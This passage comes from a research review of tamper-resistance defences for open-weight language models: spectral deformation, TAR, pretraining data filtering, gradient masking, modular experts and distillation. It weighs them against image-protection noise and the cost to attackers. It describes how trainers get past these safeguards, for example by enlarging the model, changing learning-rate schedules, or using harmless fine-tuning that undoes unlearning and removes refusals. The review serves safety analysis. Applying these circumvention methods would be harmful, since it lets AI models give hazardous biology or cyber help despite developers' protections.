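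Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their own approach. A trainer who understands the method can restore fast training by making the model larger. If M is the largest singular value in the protected model, a model about k times as large is enough to bring it down to

M^(1/k).

Suppose M is a million. Doubling the model's size reduces it to 1,000, and a sixfold increase reduces it to 10. The size needed to reach a given target grows only with the logarithm of M, so the developer has to square M to double the size the trainer needs.

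A companion theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. It assumes bounded inputs, and bounded first and second derivatives for the parts of the network other than the weight matrices, such as the activation functions. Under these assumptions, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, so the same reversal applies to every defence that works this way. Rosati and colleagues prove this for feed-forward networks and extend it to other common designs under further assumptions.

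They measured the cost on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, after modifying all its layers.

| α | Size needed to restore training, relative to the protected model |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | about 6 times |
| 10,000,000 | about 10 times |

In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The defence itself had already enlarged the model from 360 million to 876 million parameters for every user. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers modified only one layer, the reversal brought the WMDP score back above 60% in 30 steps, even with α at one billion.

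Rosati and colleagues distinguish between safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, and security, where someone is. They consider slower training useful for safety, for example to make it harder for a user to remove a model's refusals by accident. SpecDef suits that purpose only if the user can do without fine-tuning, because it blocks harmless training too. For security, they expect slower training to deter people with little skill or money, but not a state that wants to develop weapons.

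The theorem does not rule out defences that work by means other than curvature. Rosati and colleagues doubt that a developer could trap training at a high loss or move the weights far enough away, but they base this doubt on earlier research, not on the proof. The reversal also restores only the speed of training, so if a model never had a piece of hazardous knowledge, the trainer still has to find data that contain it and train on them.

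## Does leaving hazardous material out of pretraining work better?

The first TAR model still had some hazardous knowledge despite its low WMDP score. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) directly compared hiding knowledge with never learning it. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a third network, with random starting weights, to copy the English-only model in the same way. When they then trained all three on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two at every learning rate.

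Most weight-level defences start from a model that already has the hazardous knowledge, so they face the bilingual model's problem. A developer who controls pretraining can instead try to keep the model from learning it.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model lists key terms from 24,453 papers related to biological threats. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms stays in, which covers about 92% of documents.
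2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and removes those it scores as hazardous.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model. The researchers trained on 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of general text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. For the "strong" filter, they removed every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the general text and 9.4% of the later material. For the "weak" filter, they used the classifier on the later material only, and kept about half of the documents flagged there.

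The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues had to repair them before using them to measure hazardous knowledge. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at chance on that version.

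### How much fine-tuning the filtered models resisted

In their main test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on two passes through the same 24,453 papers (305 million tokens, or roughly 10,000 steps). They ran the test four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. They report that filtering resisted fine-tuning throughout, more than ten times as long as circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

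All four runs used the same learning rate, and the published curves show their average. Rosati and colleagues also tested the strongly filtered model across their sweep of learning rates. The table shows how many steps that model took to pass 60% on WMDP biology, alongside the counts for an undefended Llama model and the two weight-level defences that lasted longest at these rates.

| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3×10⁻⁵ |
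|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 48.2% | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GradDiff | 22.7% | 70 steps | 50 steps |
| Llama-3.1-8B with TAR | 29.0% | 66 steps | 66 steps |
| 6.9-billion-parameter model, strong filter | 40.8% | 47.6% after 510 steps | 126 steps |

The filtered model lasted longest at both rates, even though it started with a higher score than either defended Llama model. But the comparison is rough, because Llama is a different, more capable model and may learn faster for reasons unrelated to filtering. A fairer comparison would use the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained alongside the filtered ones, but Rosati and colleagues give no step counts for it.

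The results of 126 and 10,000 steps are hard to reconcile. The learning rates were close, 3×10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻⁵, but the tests differed. Some of the rise to 60% could come from learning to guess the answers to the original questions, and O'Brien and colleagues had tried to rule out such guessing. Guessing can't explain the whole rise if guessing by length gets only 46%. The batches and training texts may also have differed. Until someone runs both tests on the same model, the 10,000-step result applies only to the fine-tuning that produced it.

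The advantage of filtering also depends on what the developer removes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical text as the unwanted subject and compared several filters with RMU, which pushes a finished model's activations on unwanted text in a random direction. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, a trainer needed 1.5 times as many tokens to restore the medical knowledge after whole-document filtering as after RMU. The factor was 3 when the medical words stayed in the text but the model did not train on predicting them, and 13 when the filter deleted those words. The advantage from whole-document filtering is much smaller than *Deep Ignorance* suggests. Medical facts appear in many kinds of documents, so a filter that removes whole documents may miss many of them.

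### Removable parameters

Filters also make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. A developer must either discard useful text or let some hazardous text through. The paper's alternative, selective gradient masking, trains the model on all the text but stores the hazardous knowledge in weights that the developer can delete.

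They reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. How the model trains on a text depends on its label:

| Label | During the calculation | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Whole model active | Reserved part only |
| Harmless | Reserved part switched off | Everything else |
| Uncertain | Whole model active | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The arrangement in the third row helps with labelling errors. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled hazardous text mostly changes them too, because they already respond to it.

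Shilov and colleagues measured how well this works on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After the deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. With filtering, the model would have kept what it learned from all 144 million.

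They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, and counted the biology tokens needed to bring it back to the level of an ordinary model.

| How the developer removed biology | Tokens to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU on the finished model | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million |
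| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Relearning biology took about two-thirds as many tokens after gradient masking, and a tenth as many after RMU.

The method slows learning of everything else by 5–6%, so the resulting model is slightly weaker, which may explain some of its resistance to relearning. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability. The later parts of the two models' relearning curves looked much the same.

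Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built a similar system, GRAM, with a removable module for each subject. A company could keep the virology module for approved laboratories and publish the model without it. In their main experiment, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One GRAM training run replaced five separate runs on filtered data.

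A model's knowledge of a subject is scored as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss on that subject. With accurate labels, GRAM did almost as well as filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half of the training data had no label, the filtered model still scored 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, while GRAM scored 0.60. Even perfect removal would not bring either score near zero, because general skill with language lowers the loss on any text.

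Larger models also recovered less of the missing knowledge under fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning set stayed at about half a million tokens while the pretraining data grew with the model, so the test was relatively weaker for larger models. Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with a larger budget. The 1.8-billion-parameter study suggests a less favourable trend, since its larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to relearn.

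### Suppression during pretraining

Filtering keeps a model from learning a subject during pretraining, but it doesn't make the subject hard to learn later. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) does both by pretraining on a filtered corpus and interspersing ordinary training steps with steps that raise the loss on medical text. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of such papers as a model trained with filtering alone.

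This is the largest gain over filtering alone in any of these studies. It comes with worse performance on other text, although the trade-off improved as models grew. The result is only weeks old, and other groups have not yet tested it with other learning rates and schedules. Such tests could give a different result, since TAR's long plateau depended on both.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go beyond filtering by teaching the models falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with wrong facts and mixed the false versions into the last stage of training. This worked less well than filtering alone, and the filtered models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the models enough about the subject's style to guess better.

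### Cleaning a finished model

Pretraining again is expensive, but the opening experiment suggests a cheaper method for a developer with a finished model. The student that started from random weights copied the English-only model's behaviour and was slow to learn Korean. A developer can therefore hide the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new network from random weights to copy the resulting model's outputs, which no longer show that knowledge. This second step is called distillation.

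In Lee and colleagues' tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, the copies relearned far more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. To save computation, they also tried damaging the old network instead of replacing it. The student starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ stands for the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old network to erase and β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. More damage gave more resistance but required more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

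The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues used Google's Gemma-2-2B and could distil on only 0.015% as much text as its pretraining had used. Resistance improved, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88%, and other defences had a similar trade-off.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead move hazardous knowledge within a finished model. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Their method, REX, adds new experts, trains the model to send hazardous text to them, deletes them, and then applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

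On Qwen3.5-35B, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. Jin and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life sciences left out. Fine-tuning before deleting the new experts raised the score only to 42.8%, which is useful to a company preparing a release. But someone training the released model gets it without those experts. Fine-tuning that version, also without life sciences data, raised the score to 63.0%.

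The model with its experts deleted had scored 62.9% before the RMU step. Harmless fine-tuning seems to have undone only the RMU step, and the same happened with a second model (64.3% and 64.6%). If so, deleting the experts permanently removed about 20 points' worth of knowledge, while RMU only hid the other 30. Fine-tuning on hazardous data would be a harder test of whether the removed knowledge stays gone.

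The deletion also lowered accuracy on legitimate biology. On the second model, accuracy in MMLU's biology and health subjects was 68.2% with REX and 85.8% with RMU alone, while their scores on everything else were within a point of each other.

### What missing knowledge does not prevent

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model's help.

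Filtering also seems to work better for keeping out knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had pretrained on text without toxic or other harmful material. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that a model learns a technical fact from a small number of documents, but needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a bad request. Filtering therefore does little for a developer who worries that fine-tuning will remove a model's refusals.

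Filtering only lengthens training for someone with good data and enough computing power. The 305-million-token runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used less than a thousandth of the text needed for pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They expect data to be harder to get than computing power. Making the WMDP benchmark and its training texts cost over $200,000, and a collection with real hazardous detail would presumably cost more and need experts.

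How hard it is to get the omitted data depends on the field. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left certain viral genomes out of its pretraining data. Fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of the model's dual-use abilities. Public databases hold many viral genomes, so a trainer would not have to pay experts to write the data.

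Filtering also can't change a model that people have already downloaded, such as the original Qwen3.5-35B, and a trainer can start from that model instead of a filtered one. Filtering a new model's pretraining data will make more difference when the new model is clearly more capable than the unfiltered ones in circulation, or when the hazardous knowledge is too recent for those models to have learned.

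## Which lessons carry over from data to weights, and where does the comparison fail?

Altered data and weight-level defences are both meant to spoil a training run that the protector does not control, and they often fail in similar ways. The experiments used different models, tasks and measures, so most of the parallels are inferences. Zhou and colleagues provide a rare direct link, since they took the optimisation problem behind their security vectors from work on unlearnable examples.

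### Acting before the trainer

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues stressed that a person cannot change a photograph that a company has already copied. Similarly, a developer cannot change weights that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a better-protected version, but as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, an update works only if users choose to adopt it, and someone who wants the less protected version has no reason to.

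Suppose that S(B, t) is the set of training procedures that a trainer with budget B can carry out at date t. The most the trainer can get from a defended model is then

max M(A(θ0′, D)) over every A in S(B, t) and every dataset D the trainer can obtain,

where M again measures performance at the harmful task. A larger budget or a later date adds procedures to S and removes none, so this maximum can stay the same or rise but never fall. The same holds for altered photographs, with a fixed D′ and a free choice of θ0. A test at release can estimate the maximum for one budget and one date at best.

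### Preparing for the wrong trainer

Robust noise, built to withstand adversarial training, failed against simple compression, and noise built for contrastive learning failed in the same way. TAR, a defense built into a model's weights, had been prepared for several kinds of fine-tuning, but a new learning-rate schedule still restored most of the hazardous knowledge. PATCHER, another weight defense, lost much of its lead under every change to the fine-tuning that its developers tried.

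Some protection extends to trainers that the protector never simulated. Error-minimising noise worked against several kinds of network, and TAR's plateau lasted far longer than its simulated runs. In both cases the real trainer used much the same method as the simulated one, with a different network or for longer. Protection seems to fail more often when the trainer changes the method, for instance by compressing the images or using a different loss. But robust noise failed against a DenseNet-121 even though only the network had changed, and some training runs against TAR succeeded just because the random seed was different.

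### Small gradients and missing information

Error-minimising noise lets a network fit the label so easily that the gradient almost disappears, but a picture of a cat still shows the cat. The first TAR model kept its training loss high under fine-tuning, but it likewise still had some of the hazardous knowledge.

Spectral deformation most clearly separates how easily a model can be trained from what it contains. It can stop training altogether while barely changing scores on general benchmarks, so the model must still contain nearly everything it did before. A trainer can restore the training speed by enlarging the model. Rosati and colleagues also considered hiding the gradient under random variation, but they rejected the idea because researchers had easily defeated it in 2018 as a defence against adversarial examples.

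A stalled training run is weak evidence that a model lacks particular information. Testing for the information in another way gives better evidence. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did this for data by retraining only a network's last layer. Qi and colleagues did it for weights by changing the question format and by fine-tuning on harmless data.

### Tests built around the defence

An attacker will study how a protection works. SEAM makes harmful training damage a model's general ability, so the obvious test is to mix ordinary data into the harmful data. Its developers did not take that test far enough to show whether the protection holds. Work on unlearnable data has the same gap, since Zhang and colleagues' survey labels about half of the protections it covers "non-adaptive".

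The simplest way for an attacker to adapt is to train for longer. Zloczower and colleagues borrow the observation, from a 2019 guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. At the higher rates in the learning-rate sweep, fewer than 100 steps undid most weight-level defences, so by this standard they give hardly any protection against a deliberate trainer.

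Researchers can train a small image classifier many times, but fine-tuning a large language model takes far more compute. They have therefore probably run fewer adaptive tests on weight-level defences than on image protections, relative to the number of ways each could fail.

### Where altered weights differ from altered data

| | Altered data | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the change must preserve | How the picture or text looks to people | The model's useful abilities, and ideally its capacity to learn harmless tasks |
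| What the trainer lacks | The protected content | Sometimes knowledge, sometimes only the model's compliance |
| Clean examples | Whatever escaped protection | Whatever the trainer can collect or write |
| What ends the need for protection | The content stops being sensitive | Something equally capable becomes available elsewhere, or society can cope with the hazard |
| Value of a short delay | Usually small | Possibly enough |

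Compression and purification work against protective noise in images because the noise has to be faint. Changes to weights can be much larger, since nobody needs the numbers to look normal. Spectral deformation, for example, can multiply singular values by a billion. When Rosati and colleagues tried rounding the altered weights to fewer digits, roughly what JPEG compression does to a picture, the model became numerically unstable. So a countermeasure that works on images may not have a useful counterpart for weights.

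This freedom has a drawback for the developer, because protecting a model can damage its useful abilities. A photograph still looks good with protective noise added, but TAR made one Llama model much less capable before anyone had tampered with it. The conflict between protection and usefulness is worst when hazardous and useful material overlap, since a biologist and a weapon maker may need many of the same facts. Someone protecting a holiday picture doesn't face this problem, because the picture doesn't have to stay useful for training anyone's network.

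### Knowledge the model already has

A company that has never seen someone's face needs photographs to learn it, because a pretrained network cannot supply it, but someone training an open-weight model may need no new content. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that some models with defences against fine-tuning give harmful answers without any fine-tuning, because the defences leave the harmful knowledge in place.

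In the experiment with REX, fine-tuning on text without any life sciences brought back much of the biology knowledge that had seemed gone, so that knowledge must still have been in the model. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have generally found it hard to remove or substantially change knowledge once a model has learned it.

Filtering the pretraining data is the closest counterpart to protecting a photograph, because in both cases the model starts without the content and has to learn it. But the photographer tries to spoil the only copies the trainer has, while a developer who filters leaves the original papers available.

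### Training on clean harmful data

Image protection weakens quickly when some images are left unprotected. Someone who fine-tunes a defended model is in an even better position, because none of their training data is protected.

In a similar experiment on the data side, Wang, Xue and colleagues took networks trained on protected images and fine-tuned them on some of the originals. An ordinary network recovered quickly, but one trained to tolerate random changes to its weights was much harder to repair. Robust-basin defences such as VAA rely on a similar idea. The experiment suggests that altered starting weights can slow learning from clean data, but only if the network has been specifically prepared to have this effect.

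How much this matters depends on the price of clean data, which is low for removing refusals but can be high for hazardous knowledge.

### Old faces and old models

Noise that holds for two years leaves most of the problem unsolved, because faces change slowly. Models lose their lead much sooner. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares general scores on one long-running index. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had released 27 days earlier, scored 337. Even if Ergo had a perfect defence against fine-tuning, a trainer who wanted general ability could use Kimi instead.

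But a model doesn't become less dangerous just because it becomes less attractive with age. If it can help someone make a weapon today, it will presumably still be able to in ten years, when the computing to fine-tune it will be cheaper. The danger falls only to the extent that people have learned to deal with the hazard by then, for example by patching the software flaws the model can exploit.

### When is a delay enough?

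Let C_f be the cost of fine-tuning the defended model until it is useful for harm, C_s the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, and C_a the cost of getting the same ability from another available model. These costs can include money, time, data and skilled staff. A trainer who picks the cheapest route pays

min(C_f, C_s, C_a).

A developer can raise only C_f. The amounts in this example are invented.

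| Situation | C_f | C_s | C_a | Trainer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | $200 | $10 million | $5,000 | $200 |
| Defence multiplies the cost by 10 | $2,000 | $10 million | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Defence multiplies the cost by 100 | $20,000 | $10 million | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| The same defence, with an equally good undefended model | $20,000 | $10 million | $200 | $200 |

Henderson and colleagues' definition of task blocking compares a defended model with random weights, so it corresponds to C_s. C_a is usually the lower ceiling, and a defence that reaches it can't provide any more protection, so it doesn't need to last forever or make harmful training impossible. A photographer has no such ceiling unless unaltered pictures of the same person are already online.

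### OpenAI's worst-case test

When OpenAI was deciding in 2025 whether to release gpt-oss, it studied this kind of comparison. It considered a hypothetical trainer with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. In the notation above, the trainer could reach C_f but not C_s.

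OpenAI then took the trainer's role and gave the model further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving general ability. For biology, OpenAI also trained the model on specialist data and on using a web browser. The resulting model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but lower on the other three internal biology tests.

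Existing open-weight models came close as well. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was clearly ahead of the other open models only on a new troubleshooting test. On outside tests, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek with browsing. OpenAI did not fine-tune those other models, so it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what people could already do.

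Cybersecurity training barely helped. In simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored zero without hints. OpenAI blamed poor time management and trouble with tools more than a lack of hacking knowledge, so the main barrier was the models' limited general ability.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose datasets were not halved. Casper and colleagues count this as a failure of filtering and suggest that the details of the filter matter. OpenAI adds that a trainer might gain something by putting the removed documents back.

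### Open models since then

The comparison with other open models soon goes out of date. gpt-oss looked fairly safe because it was weak at hacking, but the best open models no longer have that weakness. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

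Open-weight models also follow closed models closely. In general ability, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Ergo 177 days behind. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

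These figures compare open models with closed ones, but a developer considering a defence needs to know how soon another *open* model will match its own, and whether that model will have safeguards. It may not have them, as GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

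Moonshot faced this choice in October 2026. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want open weights to extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

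| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts (unreleased) | 90.5% |

Kimi trails DeepSeek's model on this test only because of the cuts, so its release did not give would-be hackers a better starting point, at least before fine-tuning. But they can use DeepSeek's model, and Kimi improved greatly on its predecessor. The scores also don't measure how quickly fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, which someone fine-tuning it could build on. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of skills that filtering may be unable to separate.

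### The case for raising the cost

Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, although highly motivated ones remain a concern. A defence that increases the work from an evening to a month might stop most casual attempts at misuse.

Making fine-tuning take more steps could matter more for large models. The tests of weight-level defences mostly used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on which a few dozen extra steps are inexpensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up 6 terabytes, enough to fill 75 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. LoRA reduces the memory needed for training but still requires the original weights. Tse and colleagues argue that the computing and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest open models concentrate this risk among well-resourced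 actors. Multiplying an already high cost by six or ten could make fine-tuning unaffordable for some of them. It is unknown whether the defences would multiply the cost as much on a model of this size.

Raising the cost of training is most likely to work when a new open model is well ahead of the undefended ones and the trainer needs data that are hard to get, since C_a is then high. A delay of several months would give hospitals, software companies and governments time to prepare, and by then the model may no longer be the most useful one for the hazardous task. Defences can also help people avoid removing a safeguard by accident, since a tuned version of Booster held up well against weak fine-tuning on one model.

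### The case against

In measurements so far, these defences add too little work to deter anyone serious. At the fastest learning rate in the sweep, TAR raised the number of steps from 10 to 66. If a defence multiplied the cost of reversing the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat's safety training by the same factor, it would rise from under $200 to about $1,300. Filtering did better, but the longest fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* still took less than a day. All of these delays are far shorter than the months between releases of leading open models.

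One trainer can also fine-tune a model for many users. Tse and colleagues warn that a single modified copy can give many people a model without safeguards. If fine-tuning costs C_f and N people use the result, the cost per person is C_f/N, so a million-dollar job comes to $100 each for 10,000 users. People already share models this way. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight language models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Making fine-tuning harder can stop an ordinary user from doing it, but not from downloading one of these models. This objection applies less to a state or group that would keep its modified model secret, but such a trainer is also the most able to pay.

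The defence deprives honest users of some of the model's abilities or blocks their fine-tuning, while a trainer with bad intentions can pick another model. A weak defence might even do harm. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worried that people who trusted a defence would post photographs they would otherwise have kept private, and a developer might similarly release a model it would otherwise have kept closed.

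For refusals, this case seems stronger than the case for raising the cost, because the fine-tuning is cheap and undefended models are easy to find. It is weaker for hazardous knowledge that a new model never learned, because the trainer also has to find the data. Even there, how much a single developer's defences achieve depends on what others release. OpenAI warned that a series of open releases could each add little risk but together raise available capabilities to a dangerous level. The same reasoning can discourage defences, because each developer can point to an undefended rival and conclude that protecting its own model would achieve little, even if defences on all the leading open models would together raise the trainer's cost.
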